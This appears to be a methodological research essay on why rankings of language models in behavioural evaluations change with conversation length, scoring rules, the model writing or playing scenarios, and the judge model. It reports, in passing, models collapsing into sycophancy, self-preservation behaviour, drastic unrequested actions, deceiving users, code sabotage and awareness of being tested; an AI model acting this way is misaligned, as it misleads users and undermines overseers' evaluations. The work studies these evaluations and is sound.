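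Problems can also accumulate over a longer exchange. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long document-editing workflows. After 20 interactions, three frontier models had corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse.

### How two models can change places

For behaviour, a reversal needs nothing more than two models that misbehave at different points in the conversation. Suppose model A flatters the user in 10% of first turns and takes it back in the second turn half of the time. It never starts flattering later, so it ends up at 5%. Model B has a 4% chance of starting to flatter in each turn and never takes it back. The probability that B has flattered by turn n is

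1 − 0.96ⁿ

A researcher can count a conversation as flattering if flattery appears in any turn, or only if it appears in the last turn. The table shows both rates.

| Turns | A, any turn | A, final state | B, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 34% |

Model A flatters more in one-turn conversations, and B flatters more in conversations of five or ten turns. With 300 rollouts per model, both results would be significant and correct. At two turns, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. A is worse if any flattery counts (10% against 8%), and B is worse if only the final state counts (8% against 5%).

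Extra turns cause the crossing by giving B more chances to flatter and A a chance to retract. The chance to retract may be what lowered self-preference in Bloom's longer conversations.

If an evaluator ends each conversation as soon as the behaviour appears, A has no chance to retract. Every conversation in which A flatters would end after the first turn, so A's final-state rate would stay at 10%. The researcher might believe they were scoring the final state when they were scoring whether the behaviour appeared in any turn.

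The example also assumes that B's chance of giving in is the same in every turn. It might rise as pressure accumulates, or fall because the model has already rejected the user's best arguments. If models differ in this, their order can change with conversation length even if none of them ever retracts.

### Sycophancy after five, ten and 25 turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to such pressure over up to 25 turns. A simulated user holds a mistaken belief and raises a new argument each time the model disagrees. One set of 100 conversations starts from questions that assume something false, and another from requests for advice that assume a stereotype. A conversation ends when the model "collapses" by asserting the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model had collapsed by each turn.

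| Model | False claims: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The four models are in the same order in every column, so tau is 1 throughout, but the evidence for that order is stronger at some turns than at others. On false claims, Gemini and DeepSeek are one point apart at turn 5, 17 points apart at turn 10 and five points apart at turn 25. Only the gap at turn 10 is significant, assuming the conversations are independent (z = 3.4). On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Claude Sonnet 5 by nine points at turn 5 and by one point at turn 25. Claude's position is less certain because it also played the user and judged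 the replies.

Part of the agreement comes from how the rate is calculated. A conversation ends at the first collapse, so the rate at turn 25 includes every collapse from the first five turns, and a model that did badly early on can't lower its rate later.

Among the stereotype conversations still going after turn 5, Claude later collapsed in 12 of 91 (13%) and GPT-5.6 Terra in 20 of 100 (20%). Among the false-claim conversations still going at that point, Claude collapsed in 32 of 58 (55%) and GPT-5.6 Terra in 40 of 75 (53%). GPT-5.6 Terra's overall lead therefore comes from the first five turns, and after that there is no sign that it holds out better than Claude. This comparison is rough because the conversations that survive five turns differ between the two models.

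The figures also give some idea of whether pressure accumulates. If a model's chance of collapsing stayed the same from turn to turn, the turn-5 rates on false claims would imply turn-10 rates of 76% for Gemini, 75% for DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 44% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The estimates for DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra are within four points of the measured rates. Gemini reached 93%, which suggests that continued pressure made it more likely to collapse. For Claude at turn 25, the same calculation gives 93%, far above the measured 74%, presumably because the conversations that last longest are those in which the model is least likely to collapse.

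A five-turn test is a poor predictor of how a model behaves in longer conversations. In 100 conversations, GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype in the first five turns, but it had done so in ten of them by turn 10.

The ranking also clearly reverses if we include the small open models that Tang and colleagues tested. Olmo3-7b-Instruct failed to state the correct fact in 37% of its first replies to the false-claim questions, against 6% for Gemini. By turn 10, the failure rate was 70% for Olmo and 93% for Gemini. Olmo often didn't know the answer, whereas Gemini usually knew it but abandoned it during the conversation. Tang and colleagues caution against comparing the two because Olmo saw only the ten most recent turns, but up to turn 10 that is the whole conversation.

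Other recent tests compare single-turn and multi-turn versions without tracking each turn. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies sycophancy in the reasoning of models that handle images, finds that the effect of multiple turns varies widely between models. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the odds of sycophancy were 41 times as high in the single-turn version as in the multi-turn one. For GPT-5.4 Mini, on one dataset and under one kind of pressure, they were about 3.6 times as high. If two models with those ratios both had a single-turn rate of 50%, their multi-turn rates would be about 2% and 22%. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the effect reversed, and multiple turns made sycophancy more common.

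*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between its single-turn and multi-turn rankings. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. But the single-turn items cover risk areas such as offline personal safety, while the multi-turn items are grouped by the mechanism they test, so the rankings may have changed because of content rather than length. To isolate length, a study has to use the same situation in its single-turn and multi-turn versions, as Laban and colleagues did.

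### Scoring any turn or the final reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how 25 models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis, and the choice of scoring rule had a measurable effect. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and a list of things a good reply should do. In the 419 multi-turn conversations, almost all with three user turns, the judges see the whole exchange but credit only the final reply.

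When Rein and colleagues gave credit for anything the model did in any turn, rather than only the final one, another 13.5% of the criteria counted as met, and some models gained more than others. Final-turn scoring agreed better with the clinicians' marks, but the clinicians were told to mark the final turn, so this agreement can't show that final-turn scoring is the better rule.

Final-turn scoring gives no credit for help offered earlier in a conversation, even though a user can still scroll up and call a crisis line mentioned two messages before. In a sample of conversations where the model recognised the crisis but missed some recommended help, the model had offered a route to human help earlier and dropped it from the final reply in 21% of the multi-turn cases. Rein and colleagues defend final-turn scoring because the final reply is what the user receives.

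The better scoring rule for harmful behaviour depends on whether the model can undo the harm. Any-turn scoring makes sense if a model sends a blackmail message in turn 3, because an apology in turn 5 doesn't unsend it. If a model praises a bad business plan but corrects itself before the user has acted, it is better to score the final state. Publishing both rates would let readers choose between them and see which models correct themselves.

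*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests how far models support delusions, instead averages its scores over the turns of 12-turn scenarios. Averaged this way over two turns, model A in the invented example would score 7.5% and B about 6%, so A would rank as worse, although B flatters more at the end. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) records the turn in which a model first abandons its position and the number of times it changes sides. If models are ranked by the number of changes, one that gives in and then corrects itself looks worse than one that gives in and stays there.

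*FIGS* (2026), another test of multi-turn sycophancy, objects that these measures count any change of position as a failure. The simulated user never offers a valid reason to change, so a model that never changes its position scores as well as one that changes only for good reasons. This matters more in longer conversations, because a real user who keeps arguing will sometimes be right.

Ranking models at each turn also requires reliable judgments of each turn. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label individual turns but abandoned the analysis because the clinicians barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.03, compared with 0.64 when clinicians marked the final reply against the list of criteria. A narrower question may be easier to judge. For 88 of 100 turns in SPINE, a human and the judge model agreed on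 whether the target had collapsed.

### Turns allowed, turns used and tokens

"Conversation length" can mean the maximum number of turns the evaluator allows, the number of turns actually used, or the amount of text. Two models' conversations can match on one of these measures and differ on the others.

A turn limit is easy to hold constant, but the same limit can produce conversations of very different lengths. In SPINE's test of false claims, every model had a limit of 25 turns, but conversations averaged 6.0 turns with Gemini and 14.7 with GPT-5.6 Terra because Gemini collapsed sooner. The limit can also affect how a conversation begins. An evaluator that knows it has ten turns may start more gently than one that knows it has two, so the first two turns of a ten-turn conversation may not resemble a two-turn conversation.

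To keep the number of turns fixed, the evaluator has to continue each conversation to the limit, even if the behaviour appears earlier. If the judge then marks the state of the conversation after each turn, one set of transcripts gives both the any-turn and the final-state ranking at every length. Reusing the transcripts avoids running new conversations for each length, but it can make the ranking look more stable than it is, as it may have in the medical study of self-preference. Running fresh conversations at the shortest and longest lengths would show how large this effect is.

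Fixing the amount of text is harder, because some models write much more than others. Muse Spark 1.2, the top model in DistressBench, wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, so after three turns its conversation contains more than twice as much of the model's own text. Longer replies also tended to meet more criteria, and a simple adjustment for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too strong, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan makes a reply longer.

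A researcher could limit the length of each reply, but that changes the behaviour under study. Deleting old turns, as Tang and colleagues did for Olmo, keeps the prompt short but removes the model's earlier replies from its context. A better option is to vary the number of turns and the amount of text separately, by running each scenario with few and with many turns and adding neutral text to half of the conversations of each kind, so that the shorter ones reach the same number of tokens as the longer ones. If the ranking changes with the number of turns when the amount of text is the same, the extra turns caused the change.

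If the conversation continues to the turn limit after the target model has given in, the evaluator needs instructions for the remaining turns, because the user no longer has a reason to argue. The user could thank the model and change the subject, or ask whether the model is sure. Asking gives the model a chance to retract, and would probably lower the final-state rate much more for a model like A than for a model like B.

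## Changing the model that writes and plays the scenario

A target model can back down when a simulated user asks "are you sure?" but not when the user changes the subject, so the ranking may depend on which model plays the user. It may also depend on which model wrote the scenario. Researchers have varied both, but they have seldom reported how this affected the ranking.

### Four models write the same political test

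Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 each write 100 single-turn scenarios for a test of political bias, and repeated this three times. Another model then sorted the questions by topic, type and political charge.

The models wrote questions on much the same topics, but the questions differed in political charge. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-charged questions than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote considerably more conservative-charged ones. Most questions from Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were requests for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi K2 were about policy.

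Web search, as well as the charged examples mentioned earlier, changed the mix of questions when Opus 4.1 wrote them. With search, the questions were mostly neutral and heavily focused on policy. The search prompt also suggested looking at the two parties' platform pages, so those pages may explain the shift better than the search tool does.

No target model answered the questions, so this example of how a ranking could change is hypothetical. Suppose model A gives a slanted answer to 5% of neutral questions and 40% of charged ones, and model B to 15% and 25%. A would then rank as less slanted than B on neutral questions but more slanted on charged ones.

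| Share of charged questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 16% |
| 40% | 19% | 19% |
| 60% | 26% | 21% |

A looks less biased than B on a test like GPT-5's but more biased on a test with mostly charged questions, although neither model has changed. Reporting the rates for neutral and charged questions separately would reveal this. A researcher who needs a single figure can weight the two rates by a mix chosen in advance. That only works if the test has enough questions of each kind, and five charged questions out of 100 are too few.

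### Tests that favour their author

Sometimes the model that writes the test also appears in the ranking, as Opus 4.1 did in Bloom's benchmarks. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated the texts into English, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written. The table shows the average rank of each model, where 1 is best.

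| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked first on its own test, and Claude ranked last on the other two. Kendall's W for the three rankings is 0.11, below the average of 0.33 expected for random rankings.

Some of this comes from the judging, which the next section covers. To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with a metric unrelated to the three models. They measured self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative value means the model ranks better on its own test.

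| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Only judged, with texts written by people | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote and judged | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote the test and judged it than when they only wrote it. But only Claude favoured itself more when doing both than when only judging. The judging-only test used different texts, so this second comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that writing the test generally makes a biased judge more biased.

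The researchers trace the writing bias to each model's habits. In languages they know poorly, models fall back on a few patterns. Gemini, for example, got stuck repeating phrases in 22% of its texts and Claude in none, and Gemini was better than the other two models at removing its own repetitions in translation. The bias was also smaller in more varied texts. Between the least and most varied quarters of each model's texts, it shrank from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT and from −0.21 to 0.05 for Claude.

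The effect was smaller in English, which these models write well and most behavioural evaluations use. When the texts to be translated into Bemba or Aymara were in English, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chat prompts and report almost no self-bias in English and Korean. That holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

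In a test of behaviour, the bias could also run in either direction. A model might write about users it responds to well, which would lower its rate of misbehaviour, or about situations where it is especially likely to misbehave, which would raise it. Opus 4.1 wrote, played and judged Bloom's self-preservation test and still had a rate of 85%, one of the highest in Anthropic's chart, so being the evaluator didn't obviously lower its rate.

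The simplest precaution is to use an evaluator that isn't being ranked. When Xu and colleagues used their three models to rank Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3 on Bemba, all three tests gave the same order. But the gaps between those models were fairly large, so outside evaluators might still disagree about close competitors.

### Four models play the same scenarios

In their other experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that played them. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three quirks. Four models then ran the conversations with both the quirky model and its ordinary version, and Opus 4.1 judged the results.

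One quirk, "increasing pep", makes a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 ran the conversation, the quirky model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. With each of the other three models running it, the gap was about 6 points. A one-point gap does not show up in an elicitation rate if both models score below the threshold of 7. Opus 4.1 separated the quirky and ordinary models best overall.

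GPT-5 isn't necessarily a weak evaluator. Gupta and colleagues thought it was best at simulating complex technical environments, such as those for coding tasks, while Opus 4.1 was best at drawing out behaviour in conversation. The experiment may also have suited Opus 4.1, because it had written the scenarios and judged the transcripts, and all the target models were Claude models.

### Smaller gaps or a different order

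With GPT-5 as the evaluator, the gap shrank but the quirky model stayed ahead. An evaluator that suits some target models better than others can distort the ranking more, as the invented elicitation rates below illustrate.

| Target | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 7.5% | 45% |

Evaluator 2 draws out a quarter as much of the behaviour as evaluator 1 from both targets, so the gap between the targets falls from 10 points to 2.5 and their order stays the same. The smaller gap takes more rollouts to detect. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,000 rollouts per model with evaluator 2, compared with about 350 with evaluator 1. With 300 rollouts per model, evaluator 2 would put the two targets in the wrong order about 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for evaluator 1.

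Evaluator 3 is less effective than evaluator 1 on A and more effective on B, which reverses the order. More rollouts would fix evaluator 2's occasional mistakes, but with evaluator 3 they would only make the reversed order more certain. The ratio of A's rate to B's helps to distinguish the two cases, because it is 1.33 with evaluators 1 and 2 but 0.67 with evaluator 3.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without being asked, pairing each with three user models over 50 scenarios, with four runs of each. Changing the user model shifted the scores a lot but did not change the order of the assistants. Claude, playing the user, accepted 49.5% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, while GPT-5-mini and Qwen each accepted about 80%. One of the four assistants was a small Qwen model, which probably made a stable order easier to get than it would be among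 frontier models.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that results depend on which model plays the user, but it tested only one agent, GPT-4o, so its results can't show whether rankings change.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately produced an evaluator of the third type by telling a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. When the researchers applied three existing sets of checks for simulated users, none detected the favouritism. These checks look at things like how human the messages seem and whether the user sticks to the task.

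This shows that a simulated user can pass the usual checks and still distort a ranking. It doesn't show that ordinary simulated users favour particular models, since the preference here came from an instruction. Zhou and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents wasn't the one that behaved most like the real users.

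### Petri's pooled results

In Petri, one model, called the auditor, both writes and plays the scenario. It receives a short seed instruction, invents the details, plays the user and the tools, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach.

For the original Petri release, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the scores over all 25 auditor-judge pairs to reduce the effect of any one model's biases. *Petri 2.0* (2026) kept the averaging but used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Anthropic first used this setup to test ways of making the scenarios more realistic, with ten target models, and then for its main comparison. In the main comparison, each auditor ran 181 seed instructions on each target, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target.

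Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, and Anthropic describes them as performing "similarly well". GPT models were the least likely to take drastic actions that nobody had asked for, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The original comparison was also close at the top, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored about 0.15 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's announcement put Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead, while the technical report called it a rough tie.

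Petri 2.0's published scores are all averages over both auditors, so they don't show whether Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are level under both auditors or each leads under one.

Averaging removes a bias only if the auditors' biases offset each other. Suppose each auditor tests models from its own family less harshly, which lowers their scores by 4 points. After averaging, Claude and GPT models would each score 2 points too low, so the comparison between them would be fair. Gemini and Grok models would get no reduction, so they would look worse than they should next to both. The two leading models in Petri 2.0 come from the auditors' families. They may well deserve their places, and Anthropic could check by reporting Claude models' scores with the GPT auditor and GPT models' scores with the Claude auditor.

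The original release included a breakdown by target, auditor and judge, which suggests that results depend on which auditor is paired with which target. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Sonnet models. Since Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were almost tied as targets, giving GPT-5 a larger share of the audits might have reversed their order.

Anthropic couldn't confidently name a best auditor. With an earlier version of the auditor's prompt, o4-mini had drawn out much more misaligned behaviour than the others, so the ranking of auditors also depends on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro often malfunctioned as the auditor, mistaking itself for the target about 10% of the time and making at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of its transcripts. Such failures shrink the gaps between targets if they affect all targets equally, and can change the targets' ranking if they affect some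 more than others.

The effective sample is also smaller than 1,086. Each seed instruction produces six scores per target (two auditors times three judges). If those six were always identical, there would be only 181 independent scores, and a confidence interval that treated all 1,086 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Adding seed instructions also can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of auditors. If the gap between two targets varies across auditors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average gap has a standard error of at least 2.8 points with two auditors and at least 1.8 with five.

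Petri 2.0 also shows that rewriting scenarios can affect some targets more than others. Anthropic edited the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut openly expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47% in Claude models. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took fewer drastic unrequested actions, probably because the more realistic scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and among mundane material, where some models missed it. A ranking on that behaviour could therefore change because some models are better at noticing the opportunity.

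### Fixed and adaptive scenarios

A fixed test sends every target the same messages, so the researcher can make paired comparisons between targets. This works for single-turn tests, but in longer conversations the user's scripted second message may make no sense after the target's first reply.

An adaptive evaluator can respond to what the target says, drop an approach that isn't working and try another. It will usually find more misbehaviour, but each target then faces a different test. Suppose that an auditor can make up to three attempts at each scenario. Model A misbehaves in 20% of attempts and otherwise refuses so firmly that the auditor gives up. Model B misbehaves in only 10%, but it refuses hesitantly, so the auditor uses all three attempts. A's rate is 20%, while B's is

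1 − 0.9³ = 27%

B ranks as worse although it is half as likely to misbehave in any one attempt. With three attempts each, the rates would be 49% for A and 27% for B. Some early versions of Petri's auditor badgered the target, and others abandoned a promising approach after one setback. Both mistakes could lead to this kind of misranking. Anthropic improved the balance by revising the prompt, but says it is still imperfect. Reporting the number of attempts per target would show whether the auditor had pressed each one equally hard.

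There are several ways to hold part of the test constant and let the rest adapt. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the user model, its prompts and its settings the same for every target, so only the messages adapt. Its developers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user after five experts rated six candidates for realism. A realism rating wouldn't necessarily reveal the kind of favouritism that Zhou and colleagues planted.

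Petri 3.0, released in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), makes this sort of control easier because it separates the auditor and the target into components that researchers can adjust independently. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a new comparison of models, so there are still no published model rankings for each auditor from the newer versions of Petri.

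*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the new version, describes two default settings that also affect comparisons. By default, auditors can no longer write the start of the target's reply. Many frontier models don't allow this, so enabling it could give the auditor an extra tool against only some targets. The realism filter is also off by default, so a standard run of Petri 3.0 isn't directly comparable with the Petri 2.0 results.

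Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests models inside real coding tools (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). The system prompt and available tools then come from the product, so they no longer depend on the auditor. This is more realistic, but each developer's models normally run in that developer's own product, so a difference between two developers' models could come from the product rather than the model.

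*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a write-up from the MATS research programme, measured how much Petri 3.0's scenarios vary when only a short seed is fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage in 16 scenarios, five times each. Each time, the auditor invented new files, a somewhat different task and a different opportunity for sabotage, so the five repeats were more like five separate audits on one topic.

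The researchers then ran the same 16 scenarios from blueprints, which specify the files, the system prompt, the tools and the user's character in advance. Repeated runs of a scenario became very similar, and differed mainly when the target took a different path through the same environment. Gemini's output expressed suspicion of a test in three of the 80 ordinary audits and in none of the 80 with blueprints, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

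Blueprints may also make the auditor less likely to cause the behaviour it is looking for. Many of the suspicious transcripts from the ordinary audits showed the auditor nudging Gemini towards sabotage, whereas those from the blueprint audits more often showed Gemini's own choices. Neither kind of audit found a clear case of sabotage, and the study couldn't compare rankings because it had only one target. Running the same blueprints on several targets, with two or three auditors, would show whether the ranking depends on the auditor.

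## Replacing the judge with another model

Unlike a new auditor, which changes the conversations, a new judge can score the same finished transcripts. Any change in the ranking then comes from the scoring alone, and nobody has to rerun the target models. Researchers who have replaced the judge this way report rankings that range from identical to the original to barely resembling it.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

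*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the largest disagreement. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sends a request to two anonymous systems and votes for the better response. Five models judged the same pairs of responses. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the results.

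The comparisons covered nine systems. Each judge saw every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. If it didn't pick the same system both times, the result counted as a tie. Han and Kim turned the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each system from its results against the others. They made one ranking for each judge and one for the human votes.

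Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking means 2 pairs are in the opposite order. The last column covers the 23 pairs for which the human preference was statistically significant and shows how many of a judge's own significant results agreed with the voters.

| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Significant results that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
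| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as people do, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges did often disagree with individual votes, with a median Cohen's kappa (the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of 0.22. But the median tau was only 0.67, so the errors on individual comparisons didn't average out as much as predicted.

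Some of the reversed pairs are probably near-ties. Of the 33 pairs with enough direct comparisons, ten had no significant human preference, so even a judge with the same preferences as the voters might order several of them differently. This may explain part of the gap between Opus and the voters. It can't explain Luna's disagreement with them, because Luna reached a significant result on 14 of the pairs with a significant human preference and contradicted the voters on seven of those 14.

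These taus compare each judge with people, but they also limit how closely two judges can agree. Luna reversed 15 pairs and Haiku reversed 2, so their rankings must differ on 13 to 17 pairs, which gives a tau between 0.06 and 0.28. A team that replaced Haiku with Luna would get a nearly unrelated ranking from the same responses. Replacing Haiku with Flash-Lite would change at most four pairs, for a tau of at least 0.78.

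Collecting more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't solve the problem. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and checked how often each sample matched the direction of the human preference. With Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the 23 pairs with a sizeable human preference, whereas eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. With Sonnet, Opus and Luna, none of the sample sizes was enough for 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively. Running the same judge several times wouldn't have exposed this, since Luna gave the same verdict in all three runs on 81% of the comparisons that Han and Kim repeated.

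The study's human reference is a single vote per comparison, so a careless vote makes a good judge look wrong. With only nine systems, the ranking is also coarse. Every judge's tau was within the range expected if the judge disagreed with the voters at random, so we can't tell from tau alone whether a judge consistently prefers different answers from the voters or just makes mistakes.

Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Claude judges, because they chose not to open another hosting account. This doesn't change the main result, since the median of the six taus would have been 0.78, still below 0.8, even if the sixth judge had matched the human ranking perfectly.

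Luna and Haiku both ran with reasoning turned off. Haiku was still one of the two best judges, so the lack of reasoning may not by itself explain Luna's poor agreement.

The judges were also asked for a preference, and "Which response better serves the user?" leaves a lot of room for taste. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than the average voter does. A judge that checks a transcript for one described behaviour answers a narrower question. The tau of 0.17 therefore shows how much a change of judge can alter a ranking, but it doesn't predict the effect in behavioural evaluations.

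### What a second judge's agreement adds

Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check on their three cheaper judges. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant results matched the voters, compared with 90% of the results on which two judges agreed.

That improvement came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so checking each other left their accuracy unchanged at 22 of 23. When either of them checked Luna, the two judges agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven, but they reached no conclusion on the other 15. A team that had used Haiku alone would have reached a conclusion on every pair and been right slightly more often.

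Agreement between two judges therefore doesn't prove that a result is correct. Without human votes, a result shared by Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as one shared by Haiku and Luna. Widespread disagreement is more useful because it indicates that at least one judge is unsuitable, but it takes a small set of human labels to identify which.

### Two evaluations whose order mostly held

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark by the developer MiroMind, reports the opposite result. It evaluates deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports. The team replaced its GPT judges with Gemini models and rescored six systems on 70 tasks. Every overall score rose by 13 to 17 points, but the order stayed the same (τ = 1).

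The six systems were fairly easy to rank consistently, since their scores from the GPT judges ranged from 65.8 to 77.5. Three were also MiroMind's own models, which one would expect to rank by size and version. The test left out the systems with the closest scores among the full benchmark's 13, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5, which are 0.3 points apart. The change of judge raised some scores by almost four points more than others, so it could easily have reversed that pair.

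Among the six, OpenAI's system led MiroThinker-1.7 by 1.2 points with the GPT judges but by only 0.1 with the Gemini judges. On the part of the score that assesses the research process, the two swapped places, so which of them came second depended on the judge. The tau for that part was 0.87.

In *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the effect of replacing the judge depends on the measure. The benchmark gives a model images, voice clips and short biographies of several people. The model must identify the person a question is about and answer it, or decline if that person isn't among them. Oh and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with two other models and compared the rankings of 11 target models.

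| New judge | Spearman correlation, all questions | Spearman correlation, answerable questions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column is the better test of how the judge affects the rankings. About half of the questions have no answer in the material, and a program marks those by looking for phrases that signal a refusal to answer. Replacing the judge can't change those scores, which is partly why the correlation of 0.91 is high. On the questions that the judge did mark, the order of the models changed considerably, even though GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 81% to 92% of the individual answers.

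Many behavioural evaluations rank models by a mix of judged and automatic scores. To show that such a ranking survives a new judge, a researcher should report the judged scores separately.

### Two judges of emotional attachment

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measures how far chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, meaning a user's one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, who began with an ordinary request, such as help with a computer science exam. In most conversations the user then became steadily more attached or dependent, while in a control group the user did not.

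Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. The Claude judge gave 52% of turns a 0, compared with 9% for the GPT judge, whose most common score was 1. The average score was 0.60 from the Claude judge and 1.26 from the GPT judge.

The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, which corresponds to one swap between adjacent models. The published differences between the judges imply that the swapped models were GPT-5.3 and GPT-5-nano, which the Claude judge had scored only 0.01 points apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 encouraged attachment least, and the Grok and Gemini models encouraged it most.

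The judges agreed much less about individual conversations. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but the average correlation among conversations with the same target model was only 0.47. Both judges' scores clearly separated typical Grok conversations from typical Claude ones, but they often differed on which of two Claude conversations was worse.

This affected the study's other main question, whether pressure from the user makes a model behave worse. For each model and each of three kinds of pressure, Singh and colleagues compared the pressured conversations with the control group. In 10 of these 24 comparisons, the effect was significant under one judge but not the other, and in seven its direction differed between the judges. The scoring instructions may be the cause. Under them, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user scores 1 instead of 0 on three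 of the seven signals, but the GPT judge seems to have scored it that way on all seven. That raised the scores of the control conversations and left less room for pressure to raise scores further.

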